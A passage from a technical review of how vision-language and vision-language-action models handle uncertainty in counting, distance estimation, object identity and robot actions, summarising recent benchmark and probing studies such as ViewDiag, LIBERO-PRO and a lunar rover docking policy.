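The list also doesn't help if objects are missing from it. On 30 aerial images and 50 document pages, GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 listed only 68% to 88% of the objects. Their stated totals were close to the number of objects they listed, so both counts were wrong. A robot could still compare the two counts as an easy check for errors. If the model lists 12 glasses but gives a total of 14, at least one count is wrong. If both counts are 12, the model may still have missed a glass hidden behind a jug.

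On photographs with a single type of object, the two counts of GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 were about equally accurate, whether there were about 6 objects or about 44. With five types, their accuracy differed, even at an average of 48 shapes. A dinner table falls somewhere between these conditions.

#### Confidence in a wrong number

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the probability a VLM assigns to its count warns of these errors. It covered three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. The probability of the number token often exceeded 90% when the count was off by one. For example, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92 for a picture of three baseball players. Qwen2-VL was right on only 28.8% of the counting questions, so high confidence on this task is very weak evidence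 that the count is right.

Mann and colleagues report that repeated sampling partly recovers calibration. They drew ten answers per question and measured how many matched the most common one. When the model miscounted, it often switched between "Four" and "Three", and the lower agreement marked the answer as doubtful. They don't quantify how much this helps with counts.

The explanation is also odd because their sampling method draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. If "Four" has a probability of 0.92, it is the only token in that set, and all ten samples should be "Four" unless earlier words in the answer vary. Sampling would then miss the same confident errors that make token probabilities misleading. The results from frontier models also suggest that count errors tend to persist across calls. When Shi and colleagues took the median of three stated totals, the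 error fell by 23% for GPT-6.1 but by only about 1% for Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

#### Seeing the objects or naming the number

A VLM could miscount because it fails to register some objects, or because it registers them all and then produces the wrong number. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, tried to distinguish these two causes using pictures of Go boards. They trained a small VLM from scratch to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures. It counted stones perfectly up to 49 and got every count from 50 upwards wrong. The wrong answers bunched around a few numbers, such as 49, 5 and 6.

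A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal vectors, classified each position on the board by whether it held a black stone. Adding up its outputs gave the correct count for up to 120 stones, so the vision part of the network was still registering every stone. The model could also judge whether a picture and a string of characters contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%, although it could not name any of those numbers.

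Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model with ordinary training, behaved similarly on 6-by-6 boards. Its counts became unreliable above about five stones and were almost never right at 15, but the probe's sum was off by less than 0.1 stones on average.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the network already represents the quantity and fails at the last step, when it has to attach a number word. But the probe of the large model, Qwen3-VL-32B, only detects whether each position has a stone, and the researchers added up the stones themselves. This shows that the model had the information it needed to count correctly, but it may never have computed the total. The comparison test is better evidence that a network represents the total, but that evidence comes from the small model.

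Either way, the result fits GPT-6.1's correct lists and wrong totals, and it explains why counting by code works. But it applies to easy pictures, in which the stones were all the same size, lined up with the patches that the network processes, and never hid one another. On the aerial images and document pages, the lists were incomplete, so in harder scenes the errors begin when the model lists the objects, before it totals them.

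### Distances

Distance errors are larger relative to what a robot needs. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) built ViewDiag, a test in which a model estimates the distance in metres between two marked regions of a picture. It has 1,308 queries about 176 pairs of objects in 80 scenes, and each pair appears in 2 to 10 views (7.4 on average). Synthetic rooms account for 941 queries, real rooms for 72 and driving scenes for 295. The true distances come from the recorded geometry of each scene.

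The table gives each model's average error and, for six of the nine, how varied its answers were. The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each distinct answer, so a model that used seven numbers equally often would score 7.

| Model | Average error (m) | Share of the most common answer | Effective number of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth (depth model) | 4.59 | 1% | 450 |
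| DepthLM (VLM adapted for depth) | 5.77 | 4% | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 | 19% | 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 | 40% | 7.2 |
| SpatialRGPT | 7.54 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 | 56% | 3.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 7.90 | – | – |
| VILA1.5-3B | 15.14 | – | – |

Driving scenes dominate these averages. Qwen2-VL-7B was off by 16.6 metres in driving scenes, 3.7 metres in synthetic rooms and 1.0 metre in real ones. Driving scenes made up under a quarter of the queries but produced more than half of its total error. The lowest error that Bhat and Yamasaki list for real rooms is 0.58 metres, from MiniCPM-V-4.5. That might be accurate enough for deciding which side of the room to search, but not for judging that a glass is 4 centimetres from the edge of a table.

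Qwen2-VL-7B gave the same answer to 40% of all queries, and LLaVA-1.6 gave one answer to more than half. Bhat and Yamasaki also followed single pairs from view to view and found that the VLMs often kept the same wrong answer. They call this evidence insensitivity, meaning that the answer depends mostly on typical distances and only weakly on the picture.

#### Why agreement between views proves little

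The distance between two chairs doesn't change when the camera moves, so a model that measures it correctly will give the same answer from every side. A model that always answers "2 metres" will also do this, so consistency hardly helps to tell the two apart.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a robot's distance estimates are accurate in a certain room, and that accurate estimates agree across two views 95% of the time. If inaccurate estimates agree 90% of the time, then after seeing agreement the chance that the estimates are accurate is

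0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

If inaccurate estimates agreed only 10% of the time, the probability that an estimate is accurate given agreement would be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. A second look therefore helps a lot when errors vary with the view, but hardly at all when the model repeats the same error. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

Bhat and Yamasaki also looked for the stage at which a change of view stops affecting a model's distance estimate. They took 512 pairs of views for which a model had given the same distance and compared its internal vectors. In SpatialRGPT the vectors were nearly identical, so the change of view had barely affected them. In Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM the vectors differed noticeably in every sampled pair, and the difference disappeared only later, as the model produced its answer. This second pattern isn't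 a fault in itself, because a model that measured correctly would also have to turn different pictures into the same distance. DepthLM had the lowest error of all the VLMs in the test.

Part of the contrast in the table probably comes from rounding. ZoeDepth produced at least 450 different answers for 176 pairs, so its estimates must have changed between views of the same pair, perhaps only in the decimals. A VLM that writes "1.5" or "2" will look more repetitive than a depth model even if both are equally sensitive to the picture. The effective number of answers therefore exaggerates the difference in sensitivity, although rounding can't explain an answer that fits half of all queries.

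ViewDiag doesn't test whether a model's confidence tracks its distance errors, because each model gave one answer per picture without a probability. The only sign of uncertainty it could detect was an answer that changed between views, and the VLMs' answers often didn't change.

#### Newer models and better geometry

Most of the models in ViewDiag are open models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on pictures of real rooms. Each question gives the true measurements of a few other objects in the picture, which is an important aid. The score, mean relative accuracy, is the share of ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that an answer meets. An answer of 1.22 metres for a true distance of 1 metre is 22% off, so it meets six of the ten tolerances and scores 0.6.

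On questions about distance, people scored 0.79, GPT-5-mini 0.23, Qwen3-VL-32B 0.22 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.19. Xi and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 similar questions. Its average score across all question types rose from 0.37 to 0.49, but its distance score fell from 0.21 to 0.20.

Evidence on the models of late 2026 is thinner and less direct. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash place simple shapes in a flat picture to within a pixel or two, but this doesn't measure how well they judge distance in a room. In *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash controls a simulated robot arm and leaves the exact geometry to other software. In one example, a bowl appears lined up with its target in one view, but a second view at right angles shows that it is offset. Zhang, Huang and colleagues say that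 the model still combines several views imperfectly on some tasks. None of this evidence gives an error in metres, so we don't yet know whether the newest models still repeat a wrong distance from view to view.

Another approach is to let the VLM call measuring tools. Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, gave Qwen3.5-4B three tools. The first draws a three-dimensional box around a named object, the second places the boxes in a shared map of the room, and the third calculates the distance between their surfaces. All the scores below are for this model on the same 401 questions.

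| Source of the boxes | Mean relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools | 0.46 |
| OVMono3D | 0.26 |
| Cube R-CNN | 0.32 |
| 2D detector plus depth model | 0.32 |
| WildDet3D | 0.74 |
| True boxes from the dataset | 0.94 |

The rise from 0.46 to 0.94 compares the same model on the same questions, but the higher score depends on true boxes, which no robot would have. With real detectors, the best of four results was 0.74, and the other three were worse than using no tools. The gain to 0.74 may also be somewhat overstated, because the tool runs used the true boxes to help choose the clearest frames, while the run without tools got all 16 frames.

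The experiment separates the VLM's errors from errors in the boxes. A fixed script that calls the same tools on the true boxes scores 0.97, only 0.03 higher than the VLM running the procedure itself. With WildDet3D's boxes, the script and the VLM both score 0.74, so nearly all the loss there comes from bad boxes. The effect was worse for object size, where WildDet3D's longest side was typically 14% off and the score rose only from 0.58 to 0.61.

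The VLM with Cube R-CNN scored slightly higher than the script with the same boxes, 0.32 against 0.28. When the detector found no box, the VLM fell back on a guess, which was often better than what this detector would have measured. A "not found" result was useful because it let the system switch to another source. A bad box gave no such signal, and the solver turned it into a distance that looked as precise as any other.

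The VLM was also poor at recognizing when it needed the tools. On questions about direction, such as whether the lamp is to the left of someone facing the sofa, its accuracy without tools was 25.9%, below the 29.3% expected from guessing. It still answered 23% of these questions without calling any tools when they were available.

### Identities

A robot asked for "my cup" may face a table with four cups on it. Existing vision-language-action models treat "my cup" as "a cup" and choose among lookalikes more or less at random. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) describes a system that tries to find the user's cup from about five photographs of it. An open-vocabulary detector, which searches for whatever name the user types in, draws a box around every cup it finds. Each photograph counts as a vote for the box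 it resembles most, and the system selects the box with the most votes. It then tints that cup in the camera image and changes the instruction to match, for example to "pick up the red cup".

The vote selects the best match among the candidates, even if none of them is a good match. If the user's cup is in the dishwasher and the only cup on the table is a different one, the other cup gets all five votes. A unanimous vote can therefore mean either that the identification is certain or that there were no other candidates. Requiring a minimum similarity would help, but someone would have to set that minimum for objects the system has never encountered.

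Tracking the right cup during a movement is a separate problem. When the system repeated the detection and the vote in every frame, it sometimes switched from one cup to another partway through. Lee and colleagues also tried teaching the model a new internal token for the cup. This worked on still pictures, but during movement the model's attention drifted away from the cup. They settled on identifying the cup once and having a tracker follow it. This prevents switching, but a wrong first choice can stay consistently wrong, much like the distances in ViewDiag. The system also handles each camera separately, so two cameras can mark different cups. Such a disagreement would be a useful warning if a later step checked for it.

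A similar loss occurs when several objects share a name. Grange and Glantz kept only one box per name, but some of their questions depended on the nearest of several objects with the same name. This limited the score on comparing distances to 94.9%, even with perfect boxes.

#### Calling something by the wrong name

A classifier with a fixed set of labels has to divide 100% of its probability among them, so it will give an unfamiliar object a familiar label, sometimes with high confidence. A VLM can name nearly anything, but it can also report things that aren't there. Mann and colleagues tested this with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, from a benchmark designed to provoke such mistakes, about whether an object was in a picture. The table shows how well four signals separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

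| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How focused the model's attention was | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probe on internal vectors | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The probability of the answer was close to useless here, but on general questions about pictures, PaliGemma's answer probability reached an AUROC of 0.89, higher than the probe's 0.80. So even if a robot can rely on a VLM's confidence for describing a scene, that confidence may not work as well for judging whether a glass is there.

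The probe's high scores show that two of the three models contained information about their own errors that their stated probabilities didn't reflect. Extracting it required a few hundred answers to the same kind of question, already marked right or wrong. Attention did not indicate whether an answer was right. In about 15% of a sample of LLaVA-1.5's failures, attention was focused on the right object, such as a chair, but the model still answered that there was none. The mistake in those cases came after the model had found the object. This resembles the counting results and is a reason not to treat the heat maps shown in some interfaces as evidence of what a model has recognised.

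Outsiders can't run probes on frontier models, but they can compare the models with each other. Shi and colleagues asked models to click on the screen element that an instruction described, which often means picking one menu entry among many similar ones. GPT-6.1 missed about 11% of the time. Asking it again and looking for disagreement caught 17% of its misses. Comparing its click with that of a cheaper model from another company caught 61%, although this also raised more alarms. For Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 36% and 71%. A model evidently tends to repeat its mistakes about which object is meant, so a different model is a better check than a second try.

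### How specialised models and general VLMs express doubt

A depth model estimates a distance for every pixel, and the spread of those estimates over an object gives some indication of how uncertain the object's distance is. Suppose 60% of the pixels on a clear tumbler give the distance to the glass, 60 centimetres, and 40% give the distance to the wall behind it, 90 centimetres. The median is 60 centimetres, but it would be 90 if the shares were reversed. The standard deviation is about 15 centimetres in both cases, which is a clear warning. The version of ZoeDepth in ViewDiag keeps only the median, although Bhat and Yamasaki used the spread when they built the test, throwing out regions where the standard deviation of the recorded depth was more than 40% of the mean. The spread won't reveal every error, because if a depth model makes the whole room 20% too large, the estimates over an object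 can still be close together.

A detector attaches a confidence score to each box it returns, but even perfectly calibrated scores don't show how many objects it missed. Suppose there are ten glasses on a table and the detector returns five boxes, each with a score of 0.8. If four of the boxes are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the detector has missed six glasses. With open-vocabulary detectors, the score also depends on the search words, so "cup", "mug" and "tumbler" can give the same object three different scores. Before using such a score as a probability when choosing a grip, one would have to check it against labelled pictures of the robot's own surroundings, with the same search words.

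A general VLM assigns probabilities to words. In the small models that researchers have examined, these probabilities are weak evidence of whether a count is right or an object is present. More useful signs of doubt have to come from deliberately comparing the model's list of objects with its total, one sample with another, or one model's answer with another's.

Specialised models also have the advantage that their failures can be easier to spot. In Grange and Glantz's tests, the pipeline that combined a 2D detector with a depth model produced depths of up to 10,187 metres in ordinary rooms. One line of code can reject depths that large, but no such check would catch a VLM that gives the same believable distance for 40% of its queries.

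## Does doubt about what is seen reach a robot's actions?

Like the small VLMs that Mann and colleagues probed, a VLA might hold signs of its own errors that don't show in its output. That output is a movement, which the arm carries out before anyone can check it.

Doubt makes a robot safer only if the network represents it, the robot's actions depend on it, and more doubt leads to more caution. Each of these conditions can fail separately. The network might encode that a jug hides part of the table and still produce the same movement as for a clear table. Or the robot might move differently when the view gets worse, but only by going to the wrong place at full speed.

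Most experiments change what the robot sees, for example by removing an object or freezing the camera, and record what changes inside the network or in the robot's behaviour. Few experiments measure doubt itself.

### What probes can read from OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tested whether OpenVLA's internal vectors encode facts about the scene. They used ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. At every time step, the simulator supplied the true answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bowl was on the plate or in the gripper. For each of the 33 layers, the team trained one linear probe on the facts about objects and another on the facts about actions. Each probe took a weighted sum of the layer's 4,096 numbers and converted it into a probability.

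The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers on attempts they had not been trained on. Only the first layer was clearly worse. Lu and colleagues had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. All ten tasks used the same objects in the same places, apart from two black bowls, and the robot always put one of those bowls on the plate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the facts much easier to predict with probes. They removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the frames, but didn't balance the rest. If a fact is true in 95% of the frames, a probe that always outputs "yes" is 95% accurate without using any information from the network. A probe could also get "the bowl is on the plate" right by detecting how far the attempt has progressed, since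 all 50 recorded attempts succeeded.

The probes were also trained to recover the true state of the scene, not the network's doubt about it. A test for doubt would need scenes in which the picture fits two states equally well, such as a cup that could be behind either of two boxes. If the network registers the ambiguity, the probe's output should move towards 50%. Even that result would be ambiguous, because a probe trained on only a few dozen attempts can give outputs near 50% whether or not the network is in doubt.

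A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Jeong and colleagues distinguish probing, which predicts a physical quantity from the internal vector, from steering, which shifts the vector and checks whether the robot's movement changes that quantity as intended. For example, if a probe can predict the gripper's final height, steering works if pushing the vector further in some direction never lowers the expected height. They report that simple linear versions of both methods were competitive with more flexible ones in OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. So at least some of the physical information in a VLA's vectors can drive its movements. Testing whether doubt can also drive them would need a separate steering experiment.

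### Reaching for things that aren't there

One direct way to test whether a robot's actions depend on what it sees is to remove the target. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this because LIBERO tests policies on almost the same scenes it trains them on, so a policy can score above 90% by repeating memorised movements. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the bottle was removed, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped the air. When alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the arm picked up the soup. When the instruction was just "xxx", the arm still picked up the salad dressing.

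Zhou and colleagues illustrate these cases without counting how often they happened, but they do report how often the models succeeded when objects were moved. OpenVLA and π0, the VLA that Black and colleagues used to clear a table, never succeeded when the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position. π0's successor, π0.5, sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two models never did.

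A missing bottle is an extreme case of the doubt that a robot should respond to. If the arm moves the same way whether the chance that the bottle is there is 100% or zero, it can't be responding to the difference between 100% and 70%. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network failed to detect that the bottle was gone, or detected it and reached anyway.

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, ran a similar test with a real arm. They put one of four groceries on the table (ketchup, mustard, a coffee bag or olive oil) and asked for one of the same four, with 20 attempts for each combination. A robot that connects the words to the scene would pick up the object only if it was the one requested. When a different object was requested, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens,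 still picked up the one on the table in most attempts, often more than 75% of them.

In a separate test with 100 attempts per model, each instruction named an object that wasn't on the table. At best, π0.5 left the wrong object alone about 40% of the time. The figure was 10% to 15% for π0, π0-FAST and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5.

The training data explain much of this. Vo and colleagues had fine-tuned every model on 2,000 demonstrations, each with a single object on the table, which the instruction always named. A model could therefore ignore the object's name and always be right to pick up whatever was there. The test shows the result of this kind of training, and a VLA trained on some impossible requests might do better.

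Vo and colleagues raised the rate of correct refusals to about 95% without adding any impossible requests to the training data. A separate module outlines the objects, a VLM (Qwen3-VL) selects the ones that the instruction requires, and the system blanks out everything else before the picture reaches the VLA. The camera images therefore already contained enough information to tell whether the request was possible. The improvement came from removing the wrong object from the VLA's picture, not from a change in the VLA itself. The test also counts any attempt without a pick-up as correct, so an arm that kept reaching around an apparently empty table would pass.

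#### Swapping the words

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) fed 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, keeping the pictures the same and changing the instructions. In one condition, they replaced each noun with the name of one of 50 objects that appear in no LIBERO scene, which made the task impossible.

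They used activation patching to find which layers mattered. They ran the model once with the correct instruction and once with the altered one, then copied a layer's activations from the correct run into the altered run. If the copy brings the predicted movement much closer to the demonstrated one, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action. Because this takes a separate run for every layer, they also used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients with less computation.

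By the estimate that takes less computation, naming an absent object had about the same effect on GR00T N1.7 as replacing the noun with a synonym. In π0.5 it had less effect than changing the verb. Reversing a direction, such as "left" for "right", affected both models far more. So the models use the instruction, but there is little sign that they check whether the named object exists. A likely reason is that the image in LIBERO is usually enough to identify the task, so the noun adds little. The words "left" and "right" matter more when there is a plate on each side.

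The result is more secure for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. The two patching methods had a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, so the estimate that takes less computation is a poor guide to π0.5. However, a separate comparison of π0.5's internal vectors also found that absent objects changed them very little. Wulff and Cangelosi used only recorded frames, so they didn't observe what either robot would have done. They also measured error against the original demonstration, which is no longer the right movement once the instruction has changed. They caution that a change in a model's internal vectors may not affect its behaviour.

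### Choosing among several objects

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tried to separate a robot's ability to tell which object an instruction means from its ability to grasp it. Each simulated test placed five household objects in front of an arm and named one to grasp. In the easiest version, each object stayed within its own small region. The regions were larger in harder versions, until any object could be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 centimetres. The team trained policies for each version and ran 100 attempts per row of this table. SmolVLA is an open model with 0.45 billion parameters, about an eighth the size of π0.5.

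| Model and placement | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Hand ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA, regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| π0.5, regions of 12 × 16 cm | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5, anywhere | 6% | 15% | 16% |

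Emukpere and colleagues' conclusion that the policies learn how to grasp but not how to connect the words to the right object fits only some of the results. With regions of 12 by 16 centimetres, SmolVLA's hand ended up near the named object every time, and it failed mostly because it couldn't grasp the object. π0.5 had trouble grasping anything there, but nearly everything it grasped was the named object. Choosing the object becomes the main problem only when its position no longer identifies it. With objects anywhere on the table, SmolVLA grasped something in 12 attempts and got the right object in 2 of them, about what random choice among five objects would produce. Grasping also got much worse, so "robust skills" seems an overstatement.

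The clearest evidence for their conclusion comes from another test with small regions. During training, SmolVLA saw each object in three of the five regions. The test put the objects in the other two, so every object and region was familiar but the combinations were new. Success fell from 44% on familiar combinations to zero on new ones, and the hand ended near the named object in only 2% of attempts, though the arm still grasped something in 31%. The model had apparently learned where each object appeared during training rather than what it looked like.

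Emukpere and colleagues describe the failures as smooth, confident grasping motions towards seemingly arbitrary places, so a person watching the arm would have had no warning. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 didn't help SmolVLA in the hardest version, though π0.5 improved slightly.

### Does the picture fade inside the network?

A VLA might process the target properly at first and then lose track of it on the way to the action. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, looked for this by painting over the target object with the average colour of the picture and measuring how much each layer's internal vector changed. Their score for layer k is

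‖h_masked − h_original‖ / ‖h_original‖

where h is the layer's vector and the bars stand for its length. In a case study of π0.5, the score rose through the early and middle layers and fell in the late ones, which are closest to the action. Zhao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence builds up and then fades before the network produces a movement.

The drop has other possible explanations. The score is a ratio, and the vectors in this kind of network often get longer from layer to layer. If hiding the object changes a vector of length 10 by 2, the score is 0.2. If the change is still 2 in a late layer where the vector has length 40, the score is 0.05, even though nothing has been lost. Late layers are also less likely to keep details that don't matter for the next movement. If the arm has to start by moving forward whether or not the cup is there, the late vectors should be similar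 in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the problem by carrying some of the updates from earlier layers into the last third of the network, without retraining. This raised success by an average of 4.0 percentage points across several models and benchmarks. But for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, success rose only from 48.2% to 50.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from tests with altered tasks, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. In tests with swapped object positions, success fell from 9.2% to 7.2%, although the fix should have helped most there if the late layers had been losing information about the target's position. The late-layer drop is therefore weak evidence that VLAs detect an object and then fail to use that information.

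### What happens when the view gets worse

A robot whose view deteriorates should slow down, stop or keep a greater distance from things. The most extreme test is to freeze the camera. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks with 50 attempts each. Partway through an attempt, both cameras began to repeat the same frame until the end. The robot's joint readings stayed up to date, so the picture soon showed the arm in one place while the joint readings indicated another.

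π0 completed the task in 3.05% of attempts. Yu and colleagues classify the other 96.95% as unprotected failures and none as safe failures. The zero is partly a matter of definition, because a safe failure requires a final stopped state that their safeguard adds and plain π0 doesn't have. A simpler safeguard held the arm still in 96.55% of its decisions, and all of its attempts still counted as unprotected failures.

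The amount of movement is better evidence. ActFovea uses joint readings and recent actions to predict how the picture should change, then compares the prediction with the camera's picture. After it detected the frozen picture, the robot carried out an average of 259 more actions with the stopping function off and 2 with it on. The inputs therefore contained enough information to detect the problem, but π0 mostly kept acting on the old picture. ActFovea didn't reduce the success rate under normal conditions, which was 93.8% with it and 93.0% without. Yu and colleagues don't claim that stopping prevents every collision, and a sudden stop could leave a glass hanging in the gripper.

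#### The lunar rover

Damaged pictures are a subtler test than frozen ones, because the robot still receives some current information. Huang and Gao (2026), in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, trained a VLA with about four billion parameters to drive a simulated rover to a landing module without hitting boulders, craters, astronauts or other rovers. The training pictures were all clean, but the tests added dust or optical effects such as glare, with 100 scenes per condition.

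The rover hit a hazard in 10 of 100 scenes with clean pictures, in 42 when dust covered half of the picture, and in 33 with the strongest optical effects. Of its 182 failures, 158 came from hitting a hazard and only 4 from running out of time. A driver who slowed down in poor visibility would arrive late more often and crash less.

However, this rover had almost no way to act cautiously. Each output was either an 8-metre path or a short reverse movement, and outside the final docking phase the rover drove at least 2 metres before it processed a new picture. It could have steered further away from hazards or reversed, but it couldn't stop. Huang and Gao suggest training a stop action for cases of high perceptual uncertainty, which seems the obvious next experiment. The study shows that poor visibility made the rover more dangerous, but it can't show whether the network had any uncertainty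 that a stop action would have revealed.

Representing uncertainty explicitly is of little use if a robot's perception makes confident errors. Huang and Gao also tested a modular rover that built a map, marked each patch of ground as clear, uncertain or impassable, and penalized driving over uncertain ground. It hit hazards in 65 scenes with the heaviest dust and 46 with the strongest optical effects, more often than the VLA did. Its depth estimates and object labels had become wrong, so its map was wrong too. It also sometimes stalled in front of hazards that weren't there.

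#### Policies that degrade gradually

Other VLAs hold up better against degraded images, though their success rates still drop substantially. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) introduced heavy blur or fog partway through LIBERO tasks. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 81.5% of attempts with clean images and an average of 58.7% across five kinds of degradation. Fog reduced its success rate only to 78%, while an effect like frosted glass reduced it to 40%. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71.5% with clean images to an average of 43.9% with degraded ones.

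The same study shows that a policy's movements depend on the quality of the picture. Right after the damage began, the policy's new plan was typically twice as far from the plan it would have made with a clean picture as its leftover plan from a moment earlier was. But this dependence looks like error, and the measurement gives no evidence that the new plan was slower or more careful. The proposed remedy trains the policy during the task to stay closer to its earlier plan, which raised GR00T N1.7's average to 66.0%. Staying close to the earlier plan makes sense if only the picture has changed, but it is the wrong response if a hand has reached across the table in the meantime.

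### Why imitation teaches little caution

Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations. When demonstrators have more information than the robot, they have no reason to show it how to deal with doubt. This difference in information is called the imitation gap.

Suppose a cup is in one of two closed drawers, equally often in each, and the two situations look identical to the robot's camera. Opening the wrong drawer carries a penalty of 10, and a look that reveals where the cup is carries a penalty of 1. The demonstrator put the cup away, so they go straight to the correct drawer. Half of the recordings therefore show the left drawer opening, half show the right one, and none show the demonstrator looking first.

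Training gives high probability to the actions in the recordings. If the policy opens the left drawer with probability p and the right one with probability q, the average training loss is

−½ log p − ½ log q

The loss is lowest when p and q are both ½, where it equals log 2, or 0.69. A policy that looked first with probability ½ would have only ¼ left for each drawer, and its loss would rise to log 4, or 1.39. Training therefore pushes the probability of looking towards zero. The trained policy opens a drawer at random, with an average penalty of ½ × 10 = 5, when it could have looked first for a penalty of 1. More demonstrations of the same kind only make the policy match them more closely.

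In this example, the copy correctly assigns a 50% probability to each drawer, but still opens one without looking first. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the copy was never trained to look when it is uncertain.

Adding a few careful demonstrators helps only a little. Suppose a fifth of the demonstrators don't know where the cup is and look first, and nothing in the picture distinguishes their recordings from the others. A robot trained to copy them all will look a fifth of the time, without learning why those people looked, and its average penalty will be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. If every demonstrator worked only from the robot's own cameras, they would all have to look, and the robot would learn to look too. Reinforcement learning can also teach it to look, because it rewards the robot for the result, and looking has a lower average penalty than guessing.

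The two-drawer problem is an idealised case, but training often has this structure. The demonstrators in Emukpere and colleagues' study were software agents with the exact position of every object. Huang and Gao's demonstrator was a planner with direct access to the simulator's hazards, so, they note, similar pictures could come with different correct movements. They suspect this is why the rover performed poorly when they trained it to output a single path by regression. In the drawer example, regression would send the hand to a point between the two handles.

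#### When imitation does better

The lunar rover is also the best counterexample. Its demonstrator never needed to search for anything, yet Huang and Gao observed the trained rover peeking around obstacles, recovering from bad turns and trying repeatedly to line up with the docking port. When the landing module had been out of view long enough to disappear from the rover's stored frames, the rover often began a search pattern for it. Huang and Gao suggest that the policy combined pieces of different demonstrations, including many that started just before a crash. They also cite SPOC, an earlier navigation system that learned better from a demonstrator with extra information than from one limited to what the robot could observe.

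These results narrow the drawer argument but don't refute it. A rover that drives around a boulder sees the other side along the way, so its demonstrations contain useful looks by accident, which doesn't happen when a robot opens drawers. The rover evidence is also descriptive, since Huang and Gao don't measure how often the rover searched or whether it searched more when the view was worse.

Their study also shows how designers can use imitation to teach caution deliberately. Besides a path, the network learned to predict how far the rover could travel before it might meet a hazard or enter unobserved ground. The simulator calculated the correct distances for training. The rover used the predicted distance to decide when to process a new picture, so it checked again sooner when unobserved ground was near, down to the 2-metre minimum.

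| Distance driven before a new picture | Scenes with hazard contact | Average number of decisions per success |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 m | 9% | 17.2 |
| Always 6 m | 15% | 8.0 |
| Predicted by the network | 10% | 8.4 |

Using the predicted distance was almost as safe as checking every 2 metres and needed about half as many decisions. It worked because the training answers, unlike ordinary demonstrations, accounted for what the rover had and hadn't observed.

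#### Training with missing cameras

Policies can also be trained directly with missing information. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies with some camera views missing in 40% of cases and an explicit signal marking which ones. During use, the system could also fill in a missing view with a predicted image, which it withdrew if checks suggested the prediction had become unreliable.

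They tested this in 900 simulated kitchen scenes, counting only scenes that a policy could solve with all its cameras. The table shows how many of these the policy still solved in pick-and-place tasks after losing a view 30% of the way through. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, and the outside cameras show the arm and the workspace.

| Cameras lost | GR00T N1.5, original | GR00T N1.5, with the new method | π0.5, original | π0.5, with the new method |
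|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 16% | 42% | 6% | 3% |
| Outside | 17% | 62% | 24% | 57% |
| All | 0% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

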